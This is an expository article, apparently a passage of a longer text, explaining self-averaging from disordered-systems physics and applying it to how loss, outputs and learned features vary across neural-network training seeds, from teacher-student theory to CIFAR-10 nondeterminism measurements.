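# Self-averaging and seed dependence: which learned features recur across training runs

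## Self-averaging, random seeds and learned features

Before training a neural network, a program sets the network's weights, the adjustable numbers that determine what it computes, to random values and shuffles the training data. A single number, the random seed, determines these choices, so changing only the seed produces a different network. The two networks usually reach almost the same loss, the measure of error that training reduces, but their internal workings partly differ.

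Samples of a disordered material similarly differ in how their atoms are arranged, yet large samples agree on many measurements. Physicists call a quantity self-averaging if its relative spread across samples vanishes as the samples grow, so that its value in one large sample is close to the average over all of them. For networks, we can ask whether each property is self-averaging across seeds, such as the loss, the answer to a given test item, or the presence of a given internal feature, instead of asking how much the seed matters in general.

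### Two runs of one recipe

A run is one complete training of a network from its random starting point. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), three runs of the same language-model recipe with different seeds had average scores of 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 across a set of tasks. On BLiMP, a single test of grammatical knowledge, the spread was wider (1.6 points).

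Two training runs can reach the same accuracy by getting different questions right. A larger collection of runs, *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025), has ten at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Accuracy at a given size varied little between seeds, except in two of the largest models, whose loss had spiked during training. But agreement between runs on individual multiple-choice answers settled at a Cohen's kappa of about 0.5, where 1 means identical answers and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Some of the disagreement presumably comes from guessing, since these are small models.

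Looking inside a network reveals further differences, but some of them come from the tool used to look. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, twice trained a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into a dictionary of features, on the same language model, Pythia-160M. The two dictionaries shared only 42% of their features. For a larger dictionary trained on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. Only the autoencoder's seed changed in these experiments, so these percentages don't measure how much two separately trained language models differ.

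### Ensembles and relative variance

The definitions come from physics, where the problem is cleaner. In some metal alloys, magnetic atoms sit at random positions in a non-magnetic metal. Preparing the alloy fixes their positions, but their magnetic moments, called spins, keep fluctuating. Physicists use the term quenched disorder for randomness that is fixed once per sample. Aubin (2020), in *Mean-field methods and algorithmic perspectives for high-dimensional machine learning*, contrasts it with annealed disorder, in which the impurities fluctuate about as fast as the spins and belong in the same average. The ensemble is the set of all samples that one method of preparation could produce.

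Measure some quantity X, say the magnetization, in every sample. Its relative variance over the ensemble is

R = Var(X) / mean(X)²

and X is self-averaging if R goes to zero as the system grows. The square root of R is the typical deviation as a fraction of the mean, so R = 0.0001 corresponds to a spread of 1%.

The simplest case is a sum of N independent terms, each with mean μ and variance σ². Means add, which gives the sum a mean of Nμ. Variances of independent terms add too, which gives a variance of Nσ². Hence

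R = Nσ² / (Nμ)² = (σ²/μ²) × 1/N.

The number of heads in N tosses of a fair coin is a sum of N terms, each 1 for heads or 0 for tails. Each term has μ = 1/2 and σ² = 1/4, so R = 1/N. The relative spread, √R, is 10% for a hundred tosses and 0.1% for a million. Dividing the sum by N to get an average does not change R, because the factor cancels.

The 1/N law often holds in real materials even though their atoms are not independent. Wiseman and Domany (1995), in *Lack of Self-Averaging in Critical Disordered Systems*, explain why with an argument that goes back to the physicist Robert Brout. If a large sample is divided into blocks much wider than the correlation length, the distance over which one part of the material influences another, the blocks are nearly independent. The value for the whole sample is the average over the blocks, and the number of blocks grows in proportion to the sample's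 volume.

The three averages quoted above have a relative variance, R, of about 0.00002. This tiny value does not establish self-averaging, which concerns how R changes with size and therefore needs runs at several sizes. R also depends on where the scale's zero is set. If guessing would have scored 25 on those tasks, measuring scores from 25 instead of 0 would more than triple R for the same networks.

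Wiseman and Domany assume that each sample is observed for long enough to average out its thermal fluctuations, leaving only the differences between samples. When networks are compared, a test with too few questions adds measurement noise to the real differences between them. Van der Wal and colleagues suspect that the large variance in their gender-bias scores comes from unreliable benchmarks rather than real differences between seeds.

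### Why physicists take the logarithm

In the same system, one quantity can self-average while a closely related one does not. The standard example is the partition function, Z, which determines most properties of interest for a system in equilibrium. Z is a sum over all the states the system can be in, with each state weighted by the exponential of minus its energy divided by the temperature. In *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics*, Scardecchia (2025) notes that Z usually fails to self-average because it fluctuates exponentially with the size of the system, while its logarithm grows only in proportion to size and tends to self-average.

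Coins show why. If a system consists of N independent parts, its partition function is the product of N factors, one per part. Let each factor be 3 if a coin lands heads and 1 if it lands tails. The logarithm of the product is the number of heads times log 3, so its relative variance is 1/N, as before. The product itself behaves very differently. Each factor has mean 2 and variance 1, hence a relative variance of 1/4, and for a product of independent factors the relative variances compound:

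R(Z) = (1 + 1/4)^N − 1.

At N = 100 this is about five billion.

The mean of Z is then a poor guide to any actual sample. For 100 coins the mean is 2 to the power 100, but a sample with the expected 50 heads has a Z of 3 to the power 50, which is less than a millionth of that. Very rare samples with far more than 50 heads supply nearly all of the mean. Theorists of disordered systems therefore prefer to average the logarithm of Z, which gives the quenched free energy, rather than take the logarithm of the average, which gives the annealed free energy. The annealed free energy is much easier to calculate. By Jensen's inequality, it bounds the quenched free energy from one side, but the two need not be close. In the coin example, the average of the logarithm is 0.55 per coin and the logarithm of the average is 0.69 per coin, and this gap does not close as N grows.

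### Where larger samples do not help

Brout's argument requires blocks wider than the correlation length, and a sample at a critical point has none. A critical point is a temperature at which a material passes continuously from one phase to another, as when a magnet loses its magnetization when heated. The correlation length there grows to the size of the sample, so distant parts no longer vary independently.

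Wiseman and Domany tested the consequence by simulating model magnets on a square lattice, in which each bond between neighbouring spins took one of two strengths at random. Far from the critical temperature, everything they measured was strongly self-averaging, meaning that R fell in inverse proportion to the number of sites. At the critical temperature, the energy still self-averaged, but more slowly. Neither the magnetization nor the susceptibility (how strongly a magnet responds to an outside field) self-averaged there.

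Aharony and Harris (1996), in *Absence of Self-Averaging and Universal Fluctuations in Random Systems Near Critical Points*, then worked out when this happens. In some materials weak disorder leaves the behaviour at the critical point unchanged, and R still shrinks as a small power of the sample's width. In others the disorder alters the critical behaviour, and R tends to a constant as the sample grows. The second result contradicted a scaling theory proposed by Wiseman and Domany, which predicted a slow decline in that case too. Wiseman and Domany (1998), in *Self-Averaging, Distribution of Pseudo-Critical Temperatures and Finite Size Scaling*, tested this on a three-dimensional magnet with sites removed at random, and their data supported Aharony and Harris.

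In that study, the constant that R approached did not depend on how many sites were missing, but did depend on whether every sample had exactly the same number of missing sites or only the same number on average. So even a "universal" amount of variation depends on how the ensemble of samples is defined. Each sample also had its own slightly shifted critical temperature. Measuring each sample's susceptibility at its own peak, instead of at one common temperature, reduced the fluctuations between samples by a factor of 70. Comparing networks at one fixed training step could exaggerate their differences in the same way, if an ability appears suddenly and at a slightly different step in each run.

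Self-averaging also fails in other models. In *Canonical equilibrium of mean-field O(n) models in the presence of random fields* (2025), the relative variances of magnetization and susceptibility near the transition grew with system size rather than leveling off, over the sizes simulated. According to *Lack of Self Averaging and Finite Size Scaling in Critical Disordered Systems*, physicists already knew that glasses, including the magnetic kind called spin glasses, lack self-averaging throughout their ordered phase, not just at one temperature.

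With self-averaging, the number of samples needed for a given precision falls as the samples get larger, until one is enough. Without it, the number stays the same at every size, while each sample takes more computation. For neural networks, self-averaging therefore determines whether researchers can study one large model or have to train many.

### What a seed fixes in a training run

A seed initializes the pseudorandom number generator that a training program uses. In most language-model experiments it sets the starting weights and the order of the data, but the details vary. In *PolyPythias*, the program shuffled documents before packing them into fixed-length training sequences, so runs with different seeds saw the same text cut into different sequences. For the dictionary-learning tools in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024),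 the seed set the starting weights and determined which data samples went into training and evaluation. Paulo and Belrose changed only the starting weights and kept the data in the same order. An ensemble here means all the runs that one training recipe can produce when only the seed changes. These three setups therefore give different ensembles, and a feature that recurs in one may not recur as often in another.

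In theoretical work on learning, the randomness often comes from the training examples, so a new sample means a new dataset. Changing the seed does not change the dataset.

The comparison with quenched disorder is useful but inexact. Impurities in an alloy act on the spins for as long as the alloy exists, whereas training overwrites a network's starting weights, so the seed matters afterwards only through the path that training took. Runs can therefore agree without any averaging over many parts. When a straight line is fitted to data by gradual adjustment, every starting point leads to the same line because the error has a single minimum, so R is zero even though the model has only two parameters. Neural networks are not guaranteed to converge in this way, and Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement between their dictionaries to the many local minima of the tool's own training objective.

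### Neurons, features and circuits

A neuron, or hidden unit, computes a weighted sum of the numbers it receives, applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum and outputs the result, called its activation. A layer of 1,000 neurons turns each input into a list of 1,000 activations, or equivalently a point in 1,000-dimensional space.

Many neurons are polysemantic, which means that they respond in contexts with no evident meaning in common. Researchers therefore speak of features, which are properties of the input that a network represents, often as directions in the space of activations. Imagine a layer of two neurons whose activations are (1, 1) for casual French, (2, 0) for formal French, (0, 0) for casual English and (1, −1) for formal English. The first neuron gives 1 for both casual French and formal English, and the second gives 0 for both formal French and casual English, so neither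 neuron alone identifies the language or the tone. But the sum of the two activations is 2 for French and 0 for English, and the first minus the second is 2 for formal text and 0 for casual text. The layer therefore represents language and tone along two separate directions, neither of which corresponds to a single neuron.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network trained to find such directions automatically. Its encoder converts a list of activations into a much longer list in which nearly all entries are zero. Its decoder approximates the original activations by adding up a few directions, one for each nonzero entry, and training reduces the error. The directions together form the dictionary, and each is a dictionary feature. One of the dictionaries that Paulo and Belrose trained on Pythia-160M has a feature for adverbs of frequency such as "often", and the dictionary from another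 seed has a nearly identical one. The first dictionary also has a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. Its closest partner under the other seed responds to fragments of words, often in foreign languages, and points in a nearly unrelated direction. The court-citation feature is easy to understand, but a researcher who had used only the other seed would have missed it.

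Finding a partner takes some work because the numbering of hidden units is arbitrary. Swapping two hidden units in a layer, along with their incoming and outgoing connections, changes the table of weights but not what the network computes. This property is called permutation symmetry, and it gives a layer of only ten units 3,628,800 equivalent orderings. Paulo and Belrose illustrate it with a "shuffled" SAE, a copy with its features renumbered. The copy contains the same features as the original, but the two would appear to have little in common if compared entry by entry.

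Permutation symmetry also limits what one can average. Unit 5 in one run doesn't correspond to unit 5 in another. Standard random initialization draws the starting weights from the same distribution for every unit in a layer, so averaging "unit 5" over many runs gives the same result as averaging "unit 6", and any distinct roles the units had taken on are lost. A comparison between runs should either use quantities that don't depend on the numbering, such as the loss, or first match the units of one run to those of the other.

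A circuit is a set of connected components that carry out an identifiable computation. The best-known example in language models is built around induction heads, which continue repeated patterns. If a text has mentioned "Marie Curie" and the latest word is "Marie", the circuit locates the earlier "Marie" and raises the probability of the word that followed it, "Curie". Van der Wal and colleagues cite earlier work in which induction heads and several other circuits appeared in Pythia models of all sizes at a similar stage of training, between 2 and 10 billion tokens (the word fragments that such models read). This consistency across sizes doesn't establish whether training with another seed would produce the same circuit from corresponding components.

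### Organized complexity and the meaning of "typical"

Circuits are hard to describe with averages. In *Science and Complexity*, the mathematician Warren Weaver (1948) distinguished problems that averages can handle from those they can't. One of his examples is a huge billiard table with millions of balls rolling and colliding on it. Nobody could follow one ball, but it is easy to work out how many balls hit a stretch of rail per second. Similarly, a life insurance company cannot foresee any one death but knows how many to expect. Weaver called these problems of disorganized complexity. They involve a great many variables that each behave erratically, but the whole has orderly averages.

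The method breaks down if someone lines the balls up parallel to one rail and sets them all rolling straight towards the opposite side. They never collide with one another, and the usual averages are wrong. The number of balls is the same, but their positions and motions are now coordinated. Weaver called problems of this kind organized complexity and took his examples mainly from biology and economics, such as what makes an evening primrose open when it does, what a gene is, and what the price of wheat depends on. For these, he wrote, "something more is needed than the mathematics of averages".

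A network with random weights is disorganized. In *Statistical field theory for neural networks*, Helias and Dahmen (2019) study networks whose connections are fixed, independent random numbers. Each neuron receives a sum of many small inputs, and an average over many networks resembles an average over many neurons within one. Training adjusts all the weights together to reduce a common error, so they are no longer independent. A trained network contains coordinated parts, such as the heads that make up an induction circuit. Independence is sufficient for the 1/N law but not necessary, so a trained network may still have self-averaging properties, though this has to be shown.

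The billiard balls also show how easily the word "typical" can mislead. A property is typical of an ensemble if nearly all members have it and the exceptions become negligible as the system grows. Straight rows are extremely rare among all the ways of scattering balls on a table, but universal among tables set up by a person who always starts with a straight row. A claim that something is typical therefore means little until the ensemble is specified.

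Self-averaging implies one kind of typicality, that most samples have a value of X near the mean. By Chebyshev's inequality, the fraction of samples in which X differs from its mean by more than a fraction ε of that mean is at most R/ε². If R is 0.0001, at most 1% of samples lie more than 10% from the mean. In general, though, a typical value need not be near the mean, and almost no sample of the product of coin factors came near its mean. Typical behaviour is also not guaranteed. Aubin contrasts the typical case with the worst case, which bounds what could happen under the least favourable disorder.

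A binary perceptron is a simple classifier whose weights can each be only +1 or −1. Scardecchia recounts that if every setting of the weights that classifies the training examples correctly is counted equally, the typical solution is isolated, with no other solutions near it. Yet the solutions that practical algorithms find sit in rare, dense clusters, and they do better on new examples than the isolated majority. An accurate description of the typical solution would therefore be wrong about the networks that people train. For learned features, the relevant ensemble is the runs that a training recipe produces, in the proportions in which it produces them.

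The presence of a single feature can be coded as 1 if a run contains it and 0 if not. If the feature occurs in a fraction p of runs, the mean is p, the variance is p(1 − p), and R = (1 − p)/p. A feature found in half of all runs has R = 1. R approaches zero only as p approaches 1, so a feature's presence is self-averaging if and only if the feature recurs in nearly every run.

An overall figure like 42% does not determine the individual values of p. Every feature could have a 42% chance of recurring, or 42% of features could always recur and the rest never. Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs, enough to test the first possibility. If each feature had an independent 42% chance of appearing in each of the other eight SAEs, only about 1% would have no partner in any of them. The actual share was about 35%, so features must differ a great deal in how reliably they recur. Gerasimov, Rusalev and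 colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, estimate each feature's chance of reappearing and find that the stable features carry most of what matters for reconstructing activations and predicting text.

It may be possible to predict how many features are unstable but not which ones, just as an insurer can predict how many policyholders will die but not who they will be. All of this, however, concerns dictionaries trained on the same network. It is harder to know whether networks trained from different seeds divide in the same way into parts that recur and parts that do not, and whether the recurring parts, given how organized they are, would be typical enough for a statistical theory to describe.

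## Which quantities theory expects to agree in every run

For some networks far simpler than a language model, physicists can calculate which properties recur across runs and which vary with the seed. The calculation follows training from start to finish and shows how the error can be the same in every run while the role of each hidden unit differs.

### A student with two hidden units

In the standard solvable model, a network called the student learns to reproduce the outputs of another network, the teacher, whose weights never change. Straat, Abadi and colleagues (2020), in *Supervised Learning in the Presence of Concept Drift*, work through a case with two hidden units in each network. The input x is a list of N numbers, each an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The student's hidden units have weight vectors w1 and w2. The teacher's have B1 and B2,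 which have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other. The outputs are

student(x) = g(w1·x) + g(w2·x)

teacher(x) = g(B1·x) + g(B2·x)

where the dot means multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding up the results, and g is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1. At each training step the student receives one new input, and gradient descent adjusts its weights to reduce the squared difference between the two outputs. The step size is proportional to 1/N.

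The student has 2N adjustable weights, but its average error depends on only seven numbers. Four are the overlaps between student and teacher units, R_im = w_i·B_m, which measure how far student unit i points in the direction of teacher unit m. The other three are the overlaps among the student's own units, Q_ik = w_i·w_k, which give their squared lengths and the alignment between them. Physicists call such numbers order parameters: a few summary quantities that describe a large system. (R is the usual letter for these overlaps, so relative variance appears in words from here on.)

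Seven numbers are enough because the input affects the two outputs only through four sums: w1·x, w2·x, B1·x and B2·x. Each is a weighted sum of independent normal numbers, so the four together follow a Gaussian distribution with mean zero. Variances and covariances determine such a distribution completely, and here they are exactly the Qs, the Rs and the fixed overlaps between the teacher's units. Averaging half the squared difference over all inputs gives

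error = 1/3 + (1/π) Σ arcsin[Q_ik / √((1 + Q_ii)(1 + Q_kk))] − (2/π) Σ arcsin[R_im / √(2(1 + Q_ii))]

where each sum runs over all four pairs of units.

A student with zero weights has an error of 1/3. If student unit 1 copies teacher unit 1 and student unit 2 copies teacher unit 2, the three terms are 1/3, 1/3 and −2/3, so the error is zero. The error is also zero if student unit 1 copies teacher unit 2 and student unit 2 copies teacher unit 1, because a sum over all pairs does not depend on how the units are numbered.

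### Why the overlaps follow fixed curves

Each training example changes an overlap by an amount of order 1/N. Part of this change is the average over all possible inputs, and the rest depends on the particular input. After a few times N examples, the average parts add up to a change of order 1, while the random parts largely cancel, leaving a total of order √N × 1/N = 1/√N. So for large N, the overlaps follow smooth curves given by differential equations, in which time t is the number of examples divided by N.

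Physicists relied on this argument for years without a rigorous proof. Reents and Urbanczik (1998), in *Self-averaging and On-line Learning*, supplied one for any learning rule that meets three conditions:

1. Near the deterministic curve, a small change in the order parameters changes their speed by at most a proportional amount (a Lipschitz condition).
2. As N grows, the starting values of the order parameters converge to the start of the curve, and the average change per example comes to depend on the order parameters alone.
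3. The mean squared size of the changes, in units of 1/N, stays below a fixed multiple of (1 + the size of the order parameters)². This must hold everywhere, not only near the curve.

The number of order parameters must also stay the same as N grows. Under these conditions, the mean squared deviation from the curve is at most

4(1/N + l² + h²) × exp(4At)

where l and h are the errors that the second condition allows at size N, and A is a constant that does not depend on N. At any fixed time the bound goes to zero, so the order parameters are self-averaging. According to Reents and Urbanczik, the conditions hold for standard gradient training of multilayer networks like the student above, provided that the inputs are Gaussian and the starting weights are not zero.

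They also show that when the third condition fails, nearly every run still follows the curve, but the average over runs may not. In their example, a random walk takes larger steps as its vector gets longer, and extremely rare runs grow so fast that the average diverges. The average of the product of coin factors similarly differed from its typical value.

The paper's example for the first condition is a perceptron that starts from zero weights. Each input has a 50% chance of being a fixed vector that points along the teacher's weight vector, and is otherwise random. The student learns the rule perfectly in one step if the fixed input comes first, and gradually if a random one does. Each case occurs in half of all runs, however large N is, so a single training example has a lasting effect on the outcome.

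### What the equations leave to the seed

A milder form of this problem arises in the two-unit student. Random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost perpendicular, so at the start each student unit has an overlap of order 1/√N with each teacher unit. In the limit of large N, these overlaps are all zero and the two student units are interchangeable. Both units follow the same equations, so their overlaps stay equal and both turn towards the average of the two teacher vectors.

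By the error formula, the best student with two identical units has R = 0.41 and Q = 0.33 for every pair, and an error of 0.012. That is 96% below the starting value of 1/3, although neither unit matches a teacher unit. The error then stays nearly constant for a while, a stage known as the symmetric plateau. *Functional Optimisation of Online Algorithms in Multilayer Neural Networks* describes it as a stage at which the available information does not yet break the permutation symmetry among the hidden units.

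The plateau is unstable and ends because any small difference between the units grows. Let r = R_11 − R_12 be the difference between unit 1's overlaps with the two teacher units. Unit 1 ends up as a copy of teacher unit 1 if r is slightly positive and of teacher unit 2 if r is slightly negative. Each outcome has probability one half across seeds, so the final value of R_11 is 1 in half the runs and 0 in the other half, and its relative variance is 1 at every N. But the larger of R_11 and R_12 ends at 1 in every run.

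The seed also affects when the plateau ends. While r is small, it grows at a rate proportional to its size:

dr/dt = λr, with r(0) = ξ/√N

Here λ is the growth rate, and ξ is a random number of order 1 that depends on the seed. The solution is r(t) = (ξ/√N) × exp(λt). If the student has escaped once |r| reaches some fixed value r*, solving for the time gives

t = (ln N)/(2λ) − (ln|ξ|)/λ + (ln r*)/λ

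The first term is the same for every seed and grows slowly with N. The second is the seed's contribution and does not depend on N. In the table, ξ follows a standard normal distribution, r* is 1, and time is in units of 1/λ.

| N | Escape time if ξ = 1 | Escape time if ξ = 0.1 | Mean over seeds | Standard deviation over seeds | Standard deviation as share of mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.3 | 4.6 | 2.9 | 1.1 | 38% |
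| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 9.2 | 7.5 | 1.1 | 15% |

With 10,000 times as many inputs, the delay due to an unlucky seed is exactly as long as before, but it makes up a smaller share of the total escape time. The relative variance falls from 0.14 to 0.02, whereas the 1/N law would divide it by 10,000. The escape time is self-averaging by the strict definition, since its relative variance goes to zero, but this is of little practical use because bringing the relative spread down to 1% would take about 10^96 inputs.

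During the escape, even the error differs between runs. At any moment some students are still on the plateau, with an error of 0.012, while others have almost finished learning. Increasing N moves this period later without making it shorter. The theorem of Reents and Urbanczik still holds, because it concerns a fixed time t. Small deviations from the plateau grow as exp(λt), so their variance grows as exp(2λt). At t = (ln N)/(2λ), this factor equals N and cancels the 1/N that made the variance small.

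This linearized calculation is an illustration and holds only while r is small. In a real student, ξ combines several starting overlaps with the noise from early examples, which is also of order 1/√N, so the order of the data matters as well as the starting weights. More detailed studies support the general picture. *Soft Mode in the Dynamics of Over-realizable On-line Learning* (2021) reports that the plateau's length depends on the logarithm of the variance of the starting overlaps and grows in proportion to the number of student units. *Analyzing Neural Scaling Laws in Two-Layer Networks with Power-Law Data Spectra* (2024) also uses a linearized calculation and finds an exponential departure from the plateau. For large numbers of hidden units, the escape time grows as the square of that number.

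Plateaus also depend on the training method. Inoue, Park and Okada found in *On-Line Learning Theory of Soft Committee Machines with Correlated Hidden Units* that similar teacher units prolong the plateau under ordinary gradient descent. With natural gradient descent, which rescales each step to suit the geometry of the model, there was no plateau at low learning rates. Other learning problems have worse instabilities. The model in *Stochastic trapping in a solvable model of on-line independent component analysis* takes on the order of N³ steps to leave its starting region, and its random fluctuations there are large compared with its average path.

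### Networks with many hidden units

The student above has many inputs but only two hidden units, whereas a layer of a language model has thousands. Wang, Yip and Li (2024) point out in *Dynamics of meta-learning representation in the teacher-student scenario* that networks with infinitely many hidden units are a separate case that needs different assumptions and tools.

In a network whose output is the average of the outputs of m neurons, each neuron influences the others during training only through this average, to which it contributes with weight 1/m. In a very wide network, each neuron therefore responds to the population as a whole and hardly at all to any other single neuron. Neurons that start from independent random weights then stay almost independent, a result known in probability theory as propagation of chaos. As m grows, the distribution of the neurons' weights becomes deterministic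 and therefore the same for every seed, but each neuron's weights remain a random draw from it.

Suppose each of m neurons independently copies one of two teacher units, with equal probability. The share that copies the first then varies like the share of heads in m coin tosses, with a relative variance of 1/m. With 10,000 neurons, the share is between 49% and 51% in about 95% of runs. As in the two-unit student, the seed determines which teacher unit each neuron copies, but the number of neurons copying each one hardly changes between runs.

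Rare features are less certain to appear in every run. If each neuron has a probability q of acquiring some feature, a run with m neurons lacks that feature with probability (1 − q)^m. For 10,000 neurons and q = 1/1,000, this happens in about one run in 22,000. For q = 1/10,000, it happens in 37% of runs. So the distribution of neurons could be nearly the same in every run while features carried by only one or two neurons appeared for some seeds and not others. This estimate may be too pessimistic, because it assumes that neurons acquire features independently. In a finite network, a missing feature leaves an error that may push some neuron to learn it.

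How closely a finite network follows the limit depends on its width. *Dynamics of Finite Width Kernel and Prediction Fluctuations* (Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2023) calculates the variance over random starting weights for two kinds of order parameter, the network's output on a given input and the kernel. The kernel measures how similarly a layer responds to two inputs. It is the product of each neuron's activations on the two inputs, averaged over the neurons. Neither order parameter depends on how the neurons are numbered, and the variance of both falls as 1/width. The calculation is a physics-style derivation rather than a formal proof, but it closely matched simulations of two-layer networks trained on a single example.

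Training on more examples makes runs differ more. In a two-layer linear network trained on P examples, Bordelon and Pehlevan found that the variance in the training error was proportional to P/width, and their approximation broke down once P was comparable to the width. Practical networks train on far more examples than they have neurons in a layer. However, the examples in this model had no structure, so real data may cause less variance than the number of examples suggests.

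Stronger feature learning, meaning larger changes in the hidden activations, reduced the final variance in two-layer networks. In a four-layer linear network, it could make the variance peak higher during training.

The same study trained image classifiers of several widths, with eight seeds each. When Bordelon and Pehlevan compared networks at equal training accuracy, the wider ones consistently varied less between seeds, as the theory predicts. At a given training step the wider networks varied more, but they were also learning faster.

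### Lazy limits, deep networks and long training

Whether an infinitely wide network learns features depends on how its starting weights shrink as the width grows, as Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) explain in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*. If the final layer's weights shrink as 1/√width, the network is "lazy", meaning that its output changes through many tiny adjustments while its hidden activations barely move. Lazy networks can agree across seeds, but that agreement isn't evidence about learned features. If the final layer's weights shrink as 1/width, the hidden activations have to change for the network to learn. The studies of feature learning discussed here use this second scaling, known as the mean-field or maximal update parameterization (μP).

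According to *Transferable Graph Metanetworks* (2026), a μP network of width n differs from its infinite-width limit by order 1/√n. With suitable constants, the two scalings are identical at any one width, so the choice between them affects only how networks of different widths relate. Runs at a single width therefore can't show which limit applies.

Practical networks are deep as well as wide. In a residual network, each layer adds a correction to a list of numbers called the hidden state. Chaintron, Chizat and Maass (2026) proved in *ResNets of All Shapes and Sizes* that the output of such a network becomes deterministic as its depth, the width of its layers and the length of the hidden state all grow. The entries of the hidden state become independent draws from one distribution, as the neurons do in a single wide layer.

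Convergence is slow, however. With the best choice of shape, the error bound falls as the number of parameters to the power −1/6, so reducing it tenfold takes a million times as many parameters. In experiments of 15 training steps, errors in the hidden state followed this rate, while errors in the output fell somewhat faster. The proof covers a bounded number of training steps, and its constants grow faster than exponentially with that number.

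In many earlier theorems of this kind, the bound on the gap between a finite and an infinite network grew exponentially with training time, so a guarantee for a long run required impractically many neurons. *Propagation of Chaos in One-hidden-layer Neural Networks beyond Logarithmic Time* (Glasgow, Wu and Bruna, 2025) gives a bound for which the number of neurons needs to grow only as a power of the training time and the number of inputs. This result has two main conditions. The loss must curve upwards around each teacher unit, which pulls nearby neurons in, and disturbing one neuron must, on average, have little effect on the others.

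Their result covers a task in which the network spends a long time near its uninformative starting state before it learns anything, so a slow escape from an unstable state doesn't necessarily make runs differ. The two-unit student's escape depended on a few starting overlaps, whereas a wide network's escape depends on a large population of overlaps, whose distribution is nearly the same for every seed.

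### Measurements on practical networks

Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023), in *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales*, tested how well the wide limit describes image classifiers and language models. They trained μP networks of increasing width, mostly on data that did not repeat, and compared more than the loss. Sufficiently wide networks agreed in their outputs on individual test items, their kernels, the overall distribution of their neurons' inputs, and their attention patterns, which show how strongly a language model draws on each earlier word.

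The required width depended on the task. For CIFAR-5m, a set of five million small images, 128 channels per layer were enough for a full pass through the data. ImageNet, a harder image task, needed about 512 channels. Language models trained on Wikipedia text needed a width of about 4,000, which is within the range of practical models.

These comparisons between widths also bear on seeds, since networks of different widths start from different random weights. But agreement between seeds is easier to achieve than agreement between widths, because all networks of one width could agree with one another and still differ from wider ones. Vyas and colleagues separated the two effects by averaging the outputs of many networks of the same width, which removes the variance due to the seed. The averaged narrow networks still did worse than a single wide one, and this "bias of narrower width" was much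 larger than the effect of seed variance.

On the harder tasks, narrow networks fell behind as training continued, so the width needed for agreement increased with training time. Late in training, the gap between the loss and its infinite-width limit shrank as a power of the width, but the exponent varied between tasks and was far from 1, the value expected from small corrections to that limit. When the data repeated many times, training error did not converge even in the widest networks tested, although test error did if the labels were clean. Vyas and colleagues therefore limit their claim to a fixed amount of training.

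Later work has mostly supported the μP limit. *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Large Learning Rates under Standard Width Scaling* (2025) summarizes the literature as showing that this limit tracks finite networks over long periods of training, whereas finite networks deviate from the lazy limit after a few steps. This summary relies partly on the results of Vyas and colleagues, so it is not entirely independent evidence. The paper also describes long training times as much less well understood.

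None of these measurements matches individual neurons across networks. Two networks can have the same distribution of activations, and even the same kernel, when no neuron in one has a counterpart in the other. In the earlier example of a layer that represents language and tone, rotating the pair of activations by 45 degrees would change what each neuron represents but leave every kernel value unchanged. Vyas and colleagues suggest that infinite-width networks may help explain induction heads, but they did not test whether the same heads appear in every run.

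### The Discretization Hypothesis

Much of this work assumes what Simon and colleagues call the Discretization Hypothesis, that most practical networks are "noisy, finite approximations to models of infinite size". They compare this to solving a continuous equation on a grid of points, where a finer grid brings the answer closer to the exact solution. A network's width and depth would correspond to the grid's resolution.

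They acknowledge that nobody has yet made the hypothesis precise or proved it. They take it to mean that finite size typically worsens performance but saves data, time, memory and computation. Evidence that finite size has some general benefit that can't be obtained any other way would falsify it.

One result from Vyas and colleagues is weak evidence for that. When half the labels in an image dataset were noisy and the data repeated, some averaged groups of narrow networks outperformed averaged groups of wide ones. The authors suspect that this happens only with repeated data, so the benefit may not be general. Stopping the wide networks' training earlier might also have produced the same benefit.

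Most of the theorems hold the amount of training fixed as the model grows, but developers usually increase the amount of data along with the size of the model. Simon and colleagues think that studying such models probably requires limits in which both grow together. If P grows in proportion to the width, the ratio P/width stays constant, and so does the variance across seeds in Bordelon and Pehlevan's linear model. Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, also describe finite width and finite data as the main frontier beyond the idealized limits.

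The hypothesis is also mainly about performance. A network's loss could be very close to the infinite limit even if the network lacks a rare feature that another seed would have produced.

### A rule for comparing runs

The theory predicts that runs will agree on quantities that don't depend on how the units are numbered, but only away from instabilities. These quantities include the loss, the output on a fixed input, the kernel and the share of neurons with a given role. The role of a particular unit, such as unit 5, does depend on the numbering, and using a larger network will not make it agree across runs.

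If the loss drops suddenly at a different step in each run, it is better to compare the runs at equal loss or accuracy than at the same step. It is also better to record the step of the drop separately, because its spread across runs may shrink very little as the networks grow.

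## Choosing which runs to compare and how many

The theory makes predictions about a whole ensemble of training runs, but a researcher can only train a sample of them. Which runs they compare, and how many, can change the answer.

### What varies between runs

When a network trains on images, seeds often control random flips and crops as well as the starting weights and data order. Graphics processors introduce randomness that no seed controls. They may add the same numbers in a different order each time, and rounding then makes the sums differ slightly. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, measured a difference of 0.003% in the output of one such operation. Turning this randomness off made training about 15% slower.

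They then tested each source separately by training a 14-layer image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories. They did 100 runs for each source and held everything else fixed.

| What differed between runs | Standard deviation of accuracy (points) | Test images on which two runs disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | 0.23 | 10.7% |
| Data order | 0.25 | 10.6% |
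| Image flips and crops | 0.23 | 10.7% |
| Hardware rounding | 0.22 | 10.5% |
| All four | 0.26 | 10.7% |
| One bit of one starting weight | 0.21 | 10.6% |

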